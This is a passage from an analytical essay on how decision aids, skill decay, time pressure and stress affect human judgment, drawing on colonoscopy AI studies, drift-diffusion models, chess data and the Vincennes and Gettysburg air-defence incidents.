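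People also need practice to keep a skill. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. They also take an operating test each year, which matters because working the required shifts does not guarantee that they can still handle an emergency.

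### What happens to skill when a machine does the recognising

If a machine identifies the contacts, its operators identify fewer of them unaided, and by Kahneman and Klein's reasoning their skill should fade or never form. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make this argument about military command in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that AI progressively removes the conditions in which officers develop what the nineteenth-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance. The argument is plausible but theoretical. They cite research on how often people accept a machine's wrong recommendations, but people who do so may still be able to do the job alone.

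Gan and Gan make a similar distinction. An operator who performs badly when the aid fails may have lost track of the situation, become used to deferring to the aid, or lost skill. Better displays might help an operator who has lost track, but one who has lost skill needs retraining.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised, but were weaker at mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This is worrying for military aids, which mostly take over mental work. However, the experiment compared levels of automation and did not follow the same pilots over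 the years, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost.

The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel on a video screen for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

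A fall of six percentage points among veterans in so short a time would be alarming if lost skill caused it, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they cannot rule out that the doctors hurried. With AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed without it before, although a pooled analysis of trials suggests that such systems add about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues see this as consistent with a loss of ability, but a change in the patients would also fit, and adjusting for age and sex can correct for only part of that. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the detection of advanced growths did not fall, which is hard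 to reconcile with skill loss.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The odds of finding one were 7 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A small loss remains possible, but a fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent looks unlikely in this group.

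Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The habit of relying on AI might wear off after the aid is removed. That would be some comfort to a hospital but much less to a ship's crew, whose aid could fail in the middle of an attack. A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, because it had not improved their detection.

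In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years while half its rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, though over three years they could have improved for other reasons. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suspect that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely cause.

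These studies suggest that experts could lose skill rapidly, but they do not establish that this happens. The risk to people who are still learning may be greater. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which programmers with access to AI gained less mastery of an unfamiliar code library, though another experiment found no later decline in skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

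Organisations can also lose skill by deciding to stop paying for it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that chooses how much human practice to fund alongside an automated checker. With their best checker, it catches 99.3 per cent of errors but stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails its staff catch only 21.5 per cent. With their weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and do not describe any real organisation. The model also shows why a promise to retrain people after a failure is not enough. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to count, the organisation must begin with

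required skill ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 × required skill

to stay above its minimum until the training takes effect.

### Aids that train

The same technology could give people more practice, but working beside a good aid does not seem to be enough to learn what it detects. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, but once they adjusted for differences between patients, they found almost no lasting improvement.

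If an aid marks the spot before trainees have looked, they lose the chance to learn by trying it themselves. A training version could hide its answer until the trainee had given one, then show both answers with the true identity of the contact. That would provide the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, over far more cases than an officer would meet at sea. During a real attack, the delay would take time the crew needs, so this kind of training belongs in simulators and on quiet watches. Casner's team recommended extra practice for pilots, in flight or in simulators, and Inside Science reports that some airlines encourage crews to switch the automation off occasionally.

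## How accuracy falls as decision time shrinks

Practice improves fast judgments, but even skilled people make more errors when they have to answer sooner. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers unreliable evidence until it favours one of two answers strongly enough. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out the model's mathematics, which we can also use to estimate roughly what happens when a machine offers advice.

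### Evidence that builds up

Suppose an officer must decide whether a radar contact is hostile or friendly. Each sweep gives a small, unreliable clue. The officer keeps a running total, adding clues that point to "hostile" and subtracting clues that point to "friendly", and answers when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. The total tends to drift towards the correct answer, but a run of misleading clues can carry it to the wrong limit first. If the limits are close to the starting point, the officer answers quickly but is often wrong, because accurate clues have less time to outweigh misleading ones than they would with wider limits.

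In symbols, the total *x* starts at zero and changes over each short interval d*t* by

d*x* = *A* d*t* + *c* d*W*

Here *A* is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer accumulates, *c* is the strength of the noise, and d*W* is a random step that averages zero. The officer answers when *x* reaches +*z*, the correct answer, or −*z*, the wrong one. Bogacz and colleagues give the results as

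error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2*Az*/*c*²))

mean decision time = (*z* ÷ *A*) × tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. The time excludes seeing the display and pressing the key.

Suppose *A* and *c* both equal 1 and time is measured in arbitrary units. With *z* = 1, the officer errs 12 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. Halving *z* to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 units but raises the error rate to 27 per cent. Doubling *z* to 2 lowers the error rate to about 2 per cent but lengthens the average time to 1.93 units.

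An officer makes more errors under an outside deadline than when free to choose when to stop, even if the average decision time is the same. If the officer must answer at a fixed time *T*, the answer depends on whether the total is above or below zero at that moment. The error rate is then Φ(−*A*√*T*/*c*), where Φ(*y*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *y*. With *T* = 0.76, the officer is wrong 19 per cent of the time. An officer who takes 0.76 units on average, but can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue when it is mixed, is wrong 12 per cent of the time.

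The idea behind the model dates from the Second World War, when the statisticians George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently worked out when to stop collecting data and decide. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other method reaches a given error rate with fewer observations on average. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of Wald's method, so it describes an ideal decision maker. It also fits how people behave in simple laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, and reproduces their long tail of slow answers. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making*, for example, builds on the model to explain how arousal affects such judgments.

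### What an aid changes

An information aid can give the officer better evidence, which raises *A*. If *A* rises to 1.5 and nothing else changes, errors fall from 12 to 5 per cent and the average time falls from 0.76 to 0.60 units.

If a cleaner display halves the noise term *c*² but leaves *A* and *z* unchanged, errors fall to about 2 per cent, but the average decision time rises to 0.96 units because chance no longer carries the total to a limit so quickly. The officer gets faster only after learning to trust the display and lowering *z*. With *z* = 0.5, errors return to 12 per cent and the decision takes 0.38 units, half the original time. A crew with a new display may therefore need practice before it decides any faster.

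An aid may also pressure the officer to lower *z*, either because it delivers contacts faster than before or because superiors expect quicker answers from anyone who has it. The officer then saves time by accepting weaker evidence, which was possible without the aid. Bogacz and colleagues show that people who want as many correct answers as possible per unit of time lose more by setting *z* slightly too low than by setting it too high by the same amount. People in experiments often set it too high, which is sensible if they are unsure of the best setting.

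A recommendation moves the starting point, so an officer who hears "hostile" before looking at the contact begins part of the way towards that answer. Suppose that *z* = 1 and the advice moves the start by 0.5 towards the aid's answer. The table compares this with the other changes. Its figures follow from the formulas of Bogacz and colleagues, with *A*, *c* and *z* equal to 1 unless stated. They illustrate the model and are not measurements of real officers or aids.

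| Situation | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 88% | 0.76 |
| Better evidence (*A* = 1.5) | 95% | 0.60 |
| Pressure to keep up (*z* = 0.5) | 73% | 0.23 |
| Correct recommendation | 97% | 0.44 |
| Wrong recommendation | 64% | 0.79 |

### How often the advice must be right

If the aid is right in a proportion *p* of cases, it breaks even when

96.8*p* + 64.4(1 − *p*) = 88.1

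which gives *p* ≈ 0.73. At that point, the officer is exactly as accurate as without the aid, and the average decision takes 0.53 units, a saving of about 30 per cent.

The time saved does not show whether an aid is above or below this point. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the officer's accuracy to 94 per cent and cuts decision time by 38 per cent. One that is right 60 per cent of the time lowers accuracy to 84 per cent but still cuts decision time by 24 per cent.

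The break-even point depends on how far the advice moves the officer. For a shift of size *s*, it is

break-even reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*As*/*c*²))

An officer who leans half as far towards the advice (*s* = 0.25) breaks even with an aid that is right 62 per cent of the time. The formula also gives the ideal amount of trust, which is a shift that exactly matches the aid's true reliability. The officer is then as accurate as before, and the whole benefit is saved time. To become more accurate as well, the officer has to raise *z*, which uses up some of that time.

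The value of *z* does not affect the break-even point, but it strongly affects how often the officer accepts wrong advice. With *z* = 1, the officer accepts 36 per cent of the aid's wrong answers. If hurry lowers *z* to 0.75 and the shift stays at 0.5, the officer accepts 59 per cent of them. At *z* = 0.5, the advice alone is enough to reach the limit, so the officer accepts every answer the aid gives. The model therefore predicts that people will follow bad advice more often when rushed. Experiments with aids that recommend an answer can test this.

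Accepting advice without looking at the evidence can even be the best policy for a person who wants the most correct answers per unit of time. Bogacz and colleagues work out when such a person should just give the likelier answer. With *A* and *c* at 1 and an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, this applies whenever the unavoidable gap between decisions is less than about six time units, which is roughly eight times as long as the unaided decision in the table. Someone who approves a long queue of good recommendations unread may be responding sensibly to a target for output. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and shooting down a returning jet is much worse than missing one correct answer.

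The break-even figure also assumes that the aid's mistakes occur in cases of ordinary difficulty. If they occur in harder cases, where *A* is 0.5, the officer's accuracy after wrong advice is 46 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the same cases unaided. A crew may then need a more reliable aid than the break-even figure suggests.

Advice might also change how the officer reads the evidence. In experiments that Bogacz and colleagues review, one answer was correct more often than the other. When every trial was about equally hard, people shifted their starting point toward the more common answer by roughly the ideal amount. When difficulty varied, they also seemed to give more weight to evidence for that answer. Those experiments did not involve machine advice, but if a recommendation has the same effect, giving the officer more time would be a weaker remedy, because the bias would continue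 for as long as the officer kept looking.

### Longer decisions and simpler rules

*The diffusion model visualizer* describes the diffusion model as a way of analysing fast choices between two answers. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* reports that researchers have also fitted it to choices among three options and to choices between things of different value. Identifying a radar contact resembles these tasks if the officer only watches the screen, but less so if the officer can radio the aircraft and so choose which evidence to collect. The model's formulas are no guide for a staff with 20 minutes to choose among several plans.

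Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a computer simulation and two experiments to study how people change their methods for choosing among many options when time runs short. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. In the simulation, the researchers broke ten decision rules into elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and imitated time pressure by limiting the number of steps. The most thorough rule, a version of the textbook scoring procedure that weights each criterion by its importance, needed about 160 steps on average when there was no limit.

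A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, needed about 85 steps. It starts with the most important criterion, discards every option that falls below a cut-off, and repeats this with the next criterion until one option is left. Payne and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the thorough rule with unlimited steps gets 1. With only 50 steps allowed, elimination by aspects fell from 0.69 to 0.56, but in one type of problem the thorough rule fell to about 0.2. Elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem under this limit. The thorough rule often ran out of steps before it reached some of the options, and it was usually more accurate to examine every option roughly than to examine only a few in detail.

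No shortcut worked well in every situation. When one criterion mattered far more than the rest, choosing the best option on that criterion achieved 90 per cent of the thorough rule's advantage over chance, with about 40 per cent of the effort. When the criteria were similar in importance, adding up each option's scores without weighting them worked better. Satisficing (taking the first acceptable option) did reasonably well when some options were plainly inferior, but poorly when the researchers removed those options.

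This last result matters for aids that generate options. If software has already discarded the inferior plans, a hurried staff officer who takes the first acceptable one may do little better than pick at random from the rest. The chosen plan could still be good, since the remaining plans are better on average than the original set. Fire commanders are in a different position because their first option comes from experience, whereas the simulation generated its options at random.

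To see whether people adapt in the same way, Payne and colleagues asked 16 students to choose among sets of four gambles with prizes of up to $9.99. Each payoff and probability was hidden behind a box on a computer screen, and the program recorded which boxes the student opened and for how long. Half of the 40 decisions had no time limit, and the other half had a limit of 15 seconds. In a second experiment, the limit for ten other students was 25 seconds.

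| Average per decision | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, the students mainly worked faster and opened fewer boxes. With 15, they also concentrated more on the most important information and began to compare the gambles one outcome at a time instead of studying each gamble in full. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then use less information, and switch to a simpler rule only when those changes are not enough. This order is plausible, but it comes from comparing two small groups of students. The evidence for the last step is the weakest, because the main measure of a change in method narrowly missed statistical significance, although another measure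 supported it.

The students also improved quickly. With the 15-second limit, their first 20 decisions were much worse than those made without a limit, but their second 20 were about as good. Some of the harm attributed to time pressure may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the deadline, which crews can reduce by rehearsing at realistic speed.

### Whether experts lose less

Researchers can use chess to test whether expertise protects people's accuracy when they hurry, because ratings measure players' skill and computers can judge their moves. A faster clock should worsen strong players' play only a little if they mainly recognise good moves, as the recognition-primed decision model implies, and more if they rely on calculating many moves ahead.

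Early evidence favoured recognition. Klein's team reported in 1988 that tight time limits did not greatly impair expert chess play. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* then examined a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once, which left him much less time for each move. His results suggested that he played only slightly below his usual level, but this evidence comes from one exceptional player.

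Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst challenged this view in 2003 with data showing that even grandmasters blundered more in faster games, and argued that calculation is important. Gobet disputed their interpretation in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. He had co-written the study of the grandmaster and was defending his own theory, in which recognition guides a selective search. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) questions the assumption, behind much of the early evidence, that fast games leave no time to calculate. People who are good at slow chess are usually good at fast chess too, but this supports recognition only if that assumption is true. If experts also calculate more accurately than weaker players, as the paper's title asserts, they could keep their advantage in fast games without relying on recognition alone.

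In the largest dataset, extra time reduced the blunder rate by a larger proportion among higher-rated chess players, which suggests that stronger players lose proportionally more accuracy when time is short. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) drew on about 200 million games from an online chess server. To study time, the researchers used games in which each player had three minutes in total, and looked only at positions with six or fewer pieces. Computers have solved all such positions, so the researchers could be certain whether a move was a blunder, meaning that it threw away a win or a draw that perfect play would have secured.

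This does not necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because researchers can measure the increase in errors in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. Suppose hurrying raises a weak player's blunder rate from 20 to 30 per cent and a strong player's from 5 to 10 per cent. The weak player's rate has risen by more percentage points, but the strong player's has doubled. Experts can therefore still make fewer errors than novices under time pressure, even when their error rate rises by a larger proportion. For a ship's captain, the number of errors matters more than the proportional increase, so experience is still valuable when time is short.

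Anderson and colleagues also found that the blunder rate hardly changed as the clock ran down until the player had about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, when it rose sharply. The ten-second figure comes from simple endgames and does not transfer to a warship. But if other tasks have a similar threshold, saving a minute will do little for the accuracy of an officer who already has enough time, while saving a few seconds could matter a great deal for one who does not.

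The difficulty of the position, which Anderson and colleagues measured as the share of legal moves that were blunders, mattered more than time or skill. Players rated 1200 (near the bottom of the range) with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in positions where 40 per cent of moves were blunders than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did in positions where 80 per cent were. This gives some support to aids that make a situation easier to handle, as well as aids that save time, though an aid that removes options must not remove the right one.

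Chess players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position with the same time remaining. This is probably because players tend to hesitate when they do not know what to do, not because thinking longer causes errors. The drift-diffusion model produces the same pattern if *A* varies from case to case, because a low *A* makes answers both slower and less accurate. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of chess moves, therefore accounts for difficulty, measured by the gap in value between the best and second-best moves. A navy that only compared its officers' quick identifications with their slow ones might find that the quick ones were more accurate and wrongly conclude that it could safely hurry everyone.

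## What stress adds to time pressure

A chess player with ten seconds left to move is short of time but in no danger. A naval officer with as little time may also be frightened and short of sleep, with a gun firing nearby and several other contacts to watch. People call all of these conditions stress, but they have different effects, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Deadlines, overload, fatigue and fear

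Overload means having too many tasks at once. Each extra task increases the time needed for a decision, so overload creates time pressure even if the aircraft outside flies no faster. Fatigue and noise probably act differently, by making a person take in evidence more slowly. In the drift-diffusion model, this would lower *A*, whereas a deadline leads the officer to lower *z*.

Both changes can produce the same error rate. In the earlier example, halving *z* raised a rested officer's errors from 12 to 27 per cent and cut the average decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 units. A tired officer with half the usual *A* also errs 27 per cent of the time, but takes 0.92 units on average. Removing the deadline restores the hurried officer's accuracy. The tired officer could match it only by doubling *z*, which would raise the average decision time to 3.05 units, four times that of a rested officer with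 no deadline.

An aid that saves time therefore helps a hurried officer more than a tired one, who needs clearer evidence or sleep. Fear is harder to represent in the model because it may change several of these quantities at once.

### Attention, memory and first impressions

Stress tends to narrow attention to a few cues and to shrink working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why this matters in air defence. An officer may look at three or four contacts in turn within a minute. To notice that one is diving, the officer has to remember that it was at 14,000 feet a minute ago, see that it is now at 10,000, and subtract. The consoles of the time showed only the current altitude, as text, so an officer who had forgotten the earlier one would see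 no sign of a dive.

People under stress may also stick to an early interpretation of the situation and interpret later evidence to fit it. Navy medical officers who advised on the Vincennes case called this "scenario fulfillment". Weakened memory could make it worse, because a label such as "F-14" is easier to remember than the series of numbers that would contradict it.

The inverted U, or Yerkes–Dodson law, is a weak guide to decisions on a warship, though textbooks often use it to summarise the effects of stress. According to the law, performance is poor in a drowsy person, improves with arousal up to a point, and then declines. This treats arousal as a single quantity, and unless somebody measures that quantity independently, a researcher can place any result on either side of the peak after seeing it. The curve also does not show which ability will fail. On the Vincennes, the captain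 directed an effective fight against gunboats and misjudged an aircraft within the same few minutes. Defenders of the curve could answer that performance on harder tasks peaks at a lower level of arousal, but how he divided his attention explains the difference more directly.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

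The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The United States was protecting shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq, and Iraqi forces had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Crews therefore had recent practice with military contacts but almost none with an airliner that looked suspicious.

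At 0643 Greenwich time, the Vincennes began firing at Iranian gunboats. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship was inside Iranian territorial waters, but the admiral who gave permission to fire did not know that. The fight was still going on when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late.

| Greenwich time | Range and altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did | Time until the order to fire |
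|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | Entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy" | About 7 minutes |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Checked the airline timetable | 6 minutes |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning | 5 minutes |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14; a gun jammed | 4 minutes |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the admiral they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away | 3 minutes |
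| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and aimed fire-control radar at it | 2 minutes |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported a descent; the captain decided to fire | 1 minute |
| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles | None |

The label "F-14" came from a mistake with a separate control. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner answered in Mode III throughout, with the code 6760. The identification supervisor aimed his query at the area around the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He saw a Mode II code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s, and told all stations that the contact was possibly an F-14. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day carried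 signals unusually far along the surface.

About 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, the captain learned that the aircraft might be a threat. His own display stayed on the gunboats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its working gun pointed at them, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. One officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said it was possibly a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he still held fire because it was not using the radar he expected from an attacker.

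The information that reached the captain was accurate until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this in every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

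Fogarty offers two explanations for the false reports. One, from the medical officers, is that the petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted what he saw. The other is that he may have confused range with altitude, or others may have heard his falling ranges as falling altitudes. The second explanation is simpler because it does not depend on combat stress, but it does not explain why the adviser failed to check. Nobody measured the crew's stress, and the medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed.

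The witnesses also misremembered what had happened. One firmly recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but the tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. This supports the earlier worry about studies that rely on experts' memories of urgent decisions.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of the crew judged it to be a pilgrim flight. The captain considered its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and previous flights, and decided it was not a threat. The comparison suggests that a better judgment was possible from the evidence, though the Sides was not in the aircraft's path and its captain could more easily stay calm.

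Senior officers disagreed about how much the falsely reported descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided whether the captain fired, since the aircraft was approaching, had ignored warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the final report might have been pivotal. The captain's decision to hold fire at 20 miles, when he already believed the contact was an F-14, gives Crist's view some support. But by the time of the launch the range had halved and the captain believed he could wait no longer, so the effect of the report cannot be separated from that of the deadline.

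### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded a climbing contact with a Mode III code, but it did not identify the contact as an airliner or as an F-14. People entered "assumed enemy" and "F-14" themselves. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. Some accounts differ on what Aegis showed. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that it had correctly identified the plane, but Fogarty's investigation does not support this.

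The first public statements added to the confusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor, but the investigation established that it was climbing inside the corridor.

The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave no recommendation for the crew to reject. It was an information aid with accurate data that the officers did not use. The display design made the data harder to use. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show live altitude, so they had to read it as a number on a smaller display and work out the trend themselves. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the display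 to mark aircraft as "ascending" or "descending".

Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. That uncertainty seems right, because a steady climb would have weakened the case for an attack, but the wrong label, the silence on the radio and the gunfight would have remained.

### Errors in the simulator

The US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme in response to the attacks involving the Stark and the Vincennes. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the programme's pilot sessions, in which ten teams each worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. An expert watched each team and noted its errors, as navy instructors do in training.

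There were 148 errors in total. The most common was losing the tactical picture (33 cases), followed by failing to act on messages from teammates (21) and being slow to detect or respond to an important contact (15). Eighteen of the 33 losses of the tactical picture occurred in one of the five scenarios, so the situation mattered a great deal.

Some people also confused track numbers, the labels a crew uses for contacts. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's number in reports and orders when they meant a hostile one. Something similar could have happened on the Vincennes, where the airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 during its flight. At 0652, one operator called up 4474 and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away. Fogarty does not link this to the false reports of a descent, but the mix-up shows how easily an operator in a hurry could have read the wrong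 aircraft's data.

In the main baseline experiment, Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of experienced officers, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Trained navy personnel played the rest of the team, because the quality of the support teams had varied widely in the pilot sessions. Each pair faced four scenarios of about 25 minutes each, with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention and many others in the background.

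The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The mean number of these errors across teams and scenarios was 14, with a range from 9 to 22. On average, the officers took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required. Three naval experts largely agreed on how the teams ranked for errors, which makes the count more credible than one observer's opinion.

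Most of the errors were omissions, such as doing nothing when an aircraft had come close enough to fire. But when officers lost track of the situation, 55 per cent of their errors were wrong actions and 45 per cent were omissions. The most common wrong action was an improper warning, often to an aircraft still in its own country's airspace. Some officers forgot whether they had already warned a contact, or how it had responded. Others reported that an aircraft had turned away when it was still approaching, the opposite of the mistake on the Vincennes.

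Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of these errors to limited attention and working memory, and cite the difficulty of remembering past altitudes as a reason to display them. The programme later built a prototype display to do this. Their explanation of the errors is plausible, but the baseline experiment did not compare the same officers under low and high stress, so it cannot show how many errors stress caused. The scenarios gave the officers a heavy workload and ambiguous contacts but did not put anyone in danger, so they are better evidence about overload than about fear.

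Neither tally has a category for sticking with a first assessment despite conflicting new evidence, so the case for that mechanism in air defence rests more on the Vincennes incident than on these experiments.

### The same mistake with worse equipment

Thirty-six years later, the crew of the Gettysburg also expected an attack and mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat. The Houthis had responded to that day's American air strikes sooner than the crew anticipated. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that commanders had then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which so surprised the captain that he called his superiors to voice concern. The data link had also been down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

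Stress may have contributed, but the available accounts don't measure it and describe several other causes. The War Zone also reports that the radar aircraft overhead had its own radar problems, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the jets' crews conflicting information. A careful look at the readout on the Vincennes would have corrected the false report of a descent, but the Gettysburg's equipment was failing, so an officer who checked the screen more carefully could still have found the jets marked "unknown".

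Both crews also failed to stop a mistake that someone had noticed. In the Red Sea, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or failing to voice concerns.

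The Navy judged the two captains differently. Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently, given the information he used and the short time he had. The later investigators measured the Gettysburg captain's decision against all the information available to him, and found it wrong and imprudent. The decision on the Vincennes would probably fail that stricter standard too, since the correct altitude was on the ship's own displays. Anyone counting human errors has to decide whether to include decisions that were reasonable given bad information when better information was within reach.

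### Training under stress

Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an attempt to prepare teams for such conditions. At the Naval Postgraduate School, six five-person teams of student officers each completed one low-stress and one high-stress simulated air-defence scenario. Two teams then served as a control group, two learned to recognise signs of stress and help overloaded teammates, and two learned this along with a routine for sharing information. All six teams then completed another scenario at each stress level.

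The routine required the tactical action officer to summarise the situation periodically. The others could then stay quiet unless they knew something that contradicted the summary, which left more time for the work. Green concluded that the training significantly changed how well teams performed, but found no conclusive effect of the stress level. With only two teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. The results support teaching teamwork but do not show that the training protects people from stress, because the high-stress scenarios did not clearly worsen performance.

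If a shared summary is wrong, the team depends on someone to challenge it and on the leader to listen. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested a commercial flight did not lead anyone to reconsider the "F-14" label. A useful drill would therefore include false summaries and test both whether subordinates object and whether leaders respond.

General readiness was not enough on the Vincennes. The Navy had given the ship its highest training rating, and in May its crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near an air base in the Philippines. But the crew had never been in combat, the officer coordinating air defence had not finished qualifying for that post, and the ship had missed two exercises designed for the Middle East because it left early. Crist wanted battle simulations to include the effects of peak overload and stress. Fogarty recommended flying some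 practice drones along airliner routes with civilian transponder codes, close to other drones that imitated attackers. Crews would then have to practise holding fire as well as shooting quickly.

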